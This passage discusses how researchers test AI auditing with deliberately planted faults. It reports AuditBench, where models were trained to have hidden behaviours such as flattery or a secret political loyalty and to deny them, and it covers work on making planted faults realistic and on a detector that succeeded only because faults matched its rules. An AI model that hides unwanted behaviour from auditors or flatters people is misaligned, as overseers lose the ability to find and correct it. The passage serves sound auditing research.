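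Planting faults in the model itself is more realistic. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 unwanted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to admit to it. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong. At least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of investigations. This rose to 58.0 percent with the best additional tool, which used another model to write varied texts for the tested model to continue.

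The results depended strongly on how the researchers had planted the fault. With that tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80 percent of investigations of models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but it did much worse on models that had learned from example conversations. Nobody knows which kind of planted fault is more like one that arises by accident, so we can't use these results to estimate how many natural faults the agent would find.

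Planted faults can also be too easy to catch. *CatchBench* (2026), which alters records of AI agents' work, requires each fault to match a documented type of failure. It also checks that a simple program can't identify the altered records from traces of the editing, and has people confirm a sample of the faults. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a detector caught all 50 planted faults in one test, but each fault removed exactly what the detector's rules checked for. The paper claims this result only for faults of that type.
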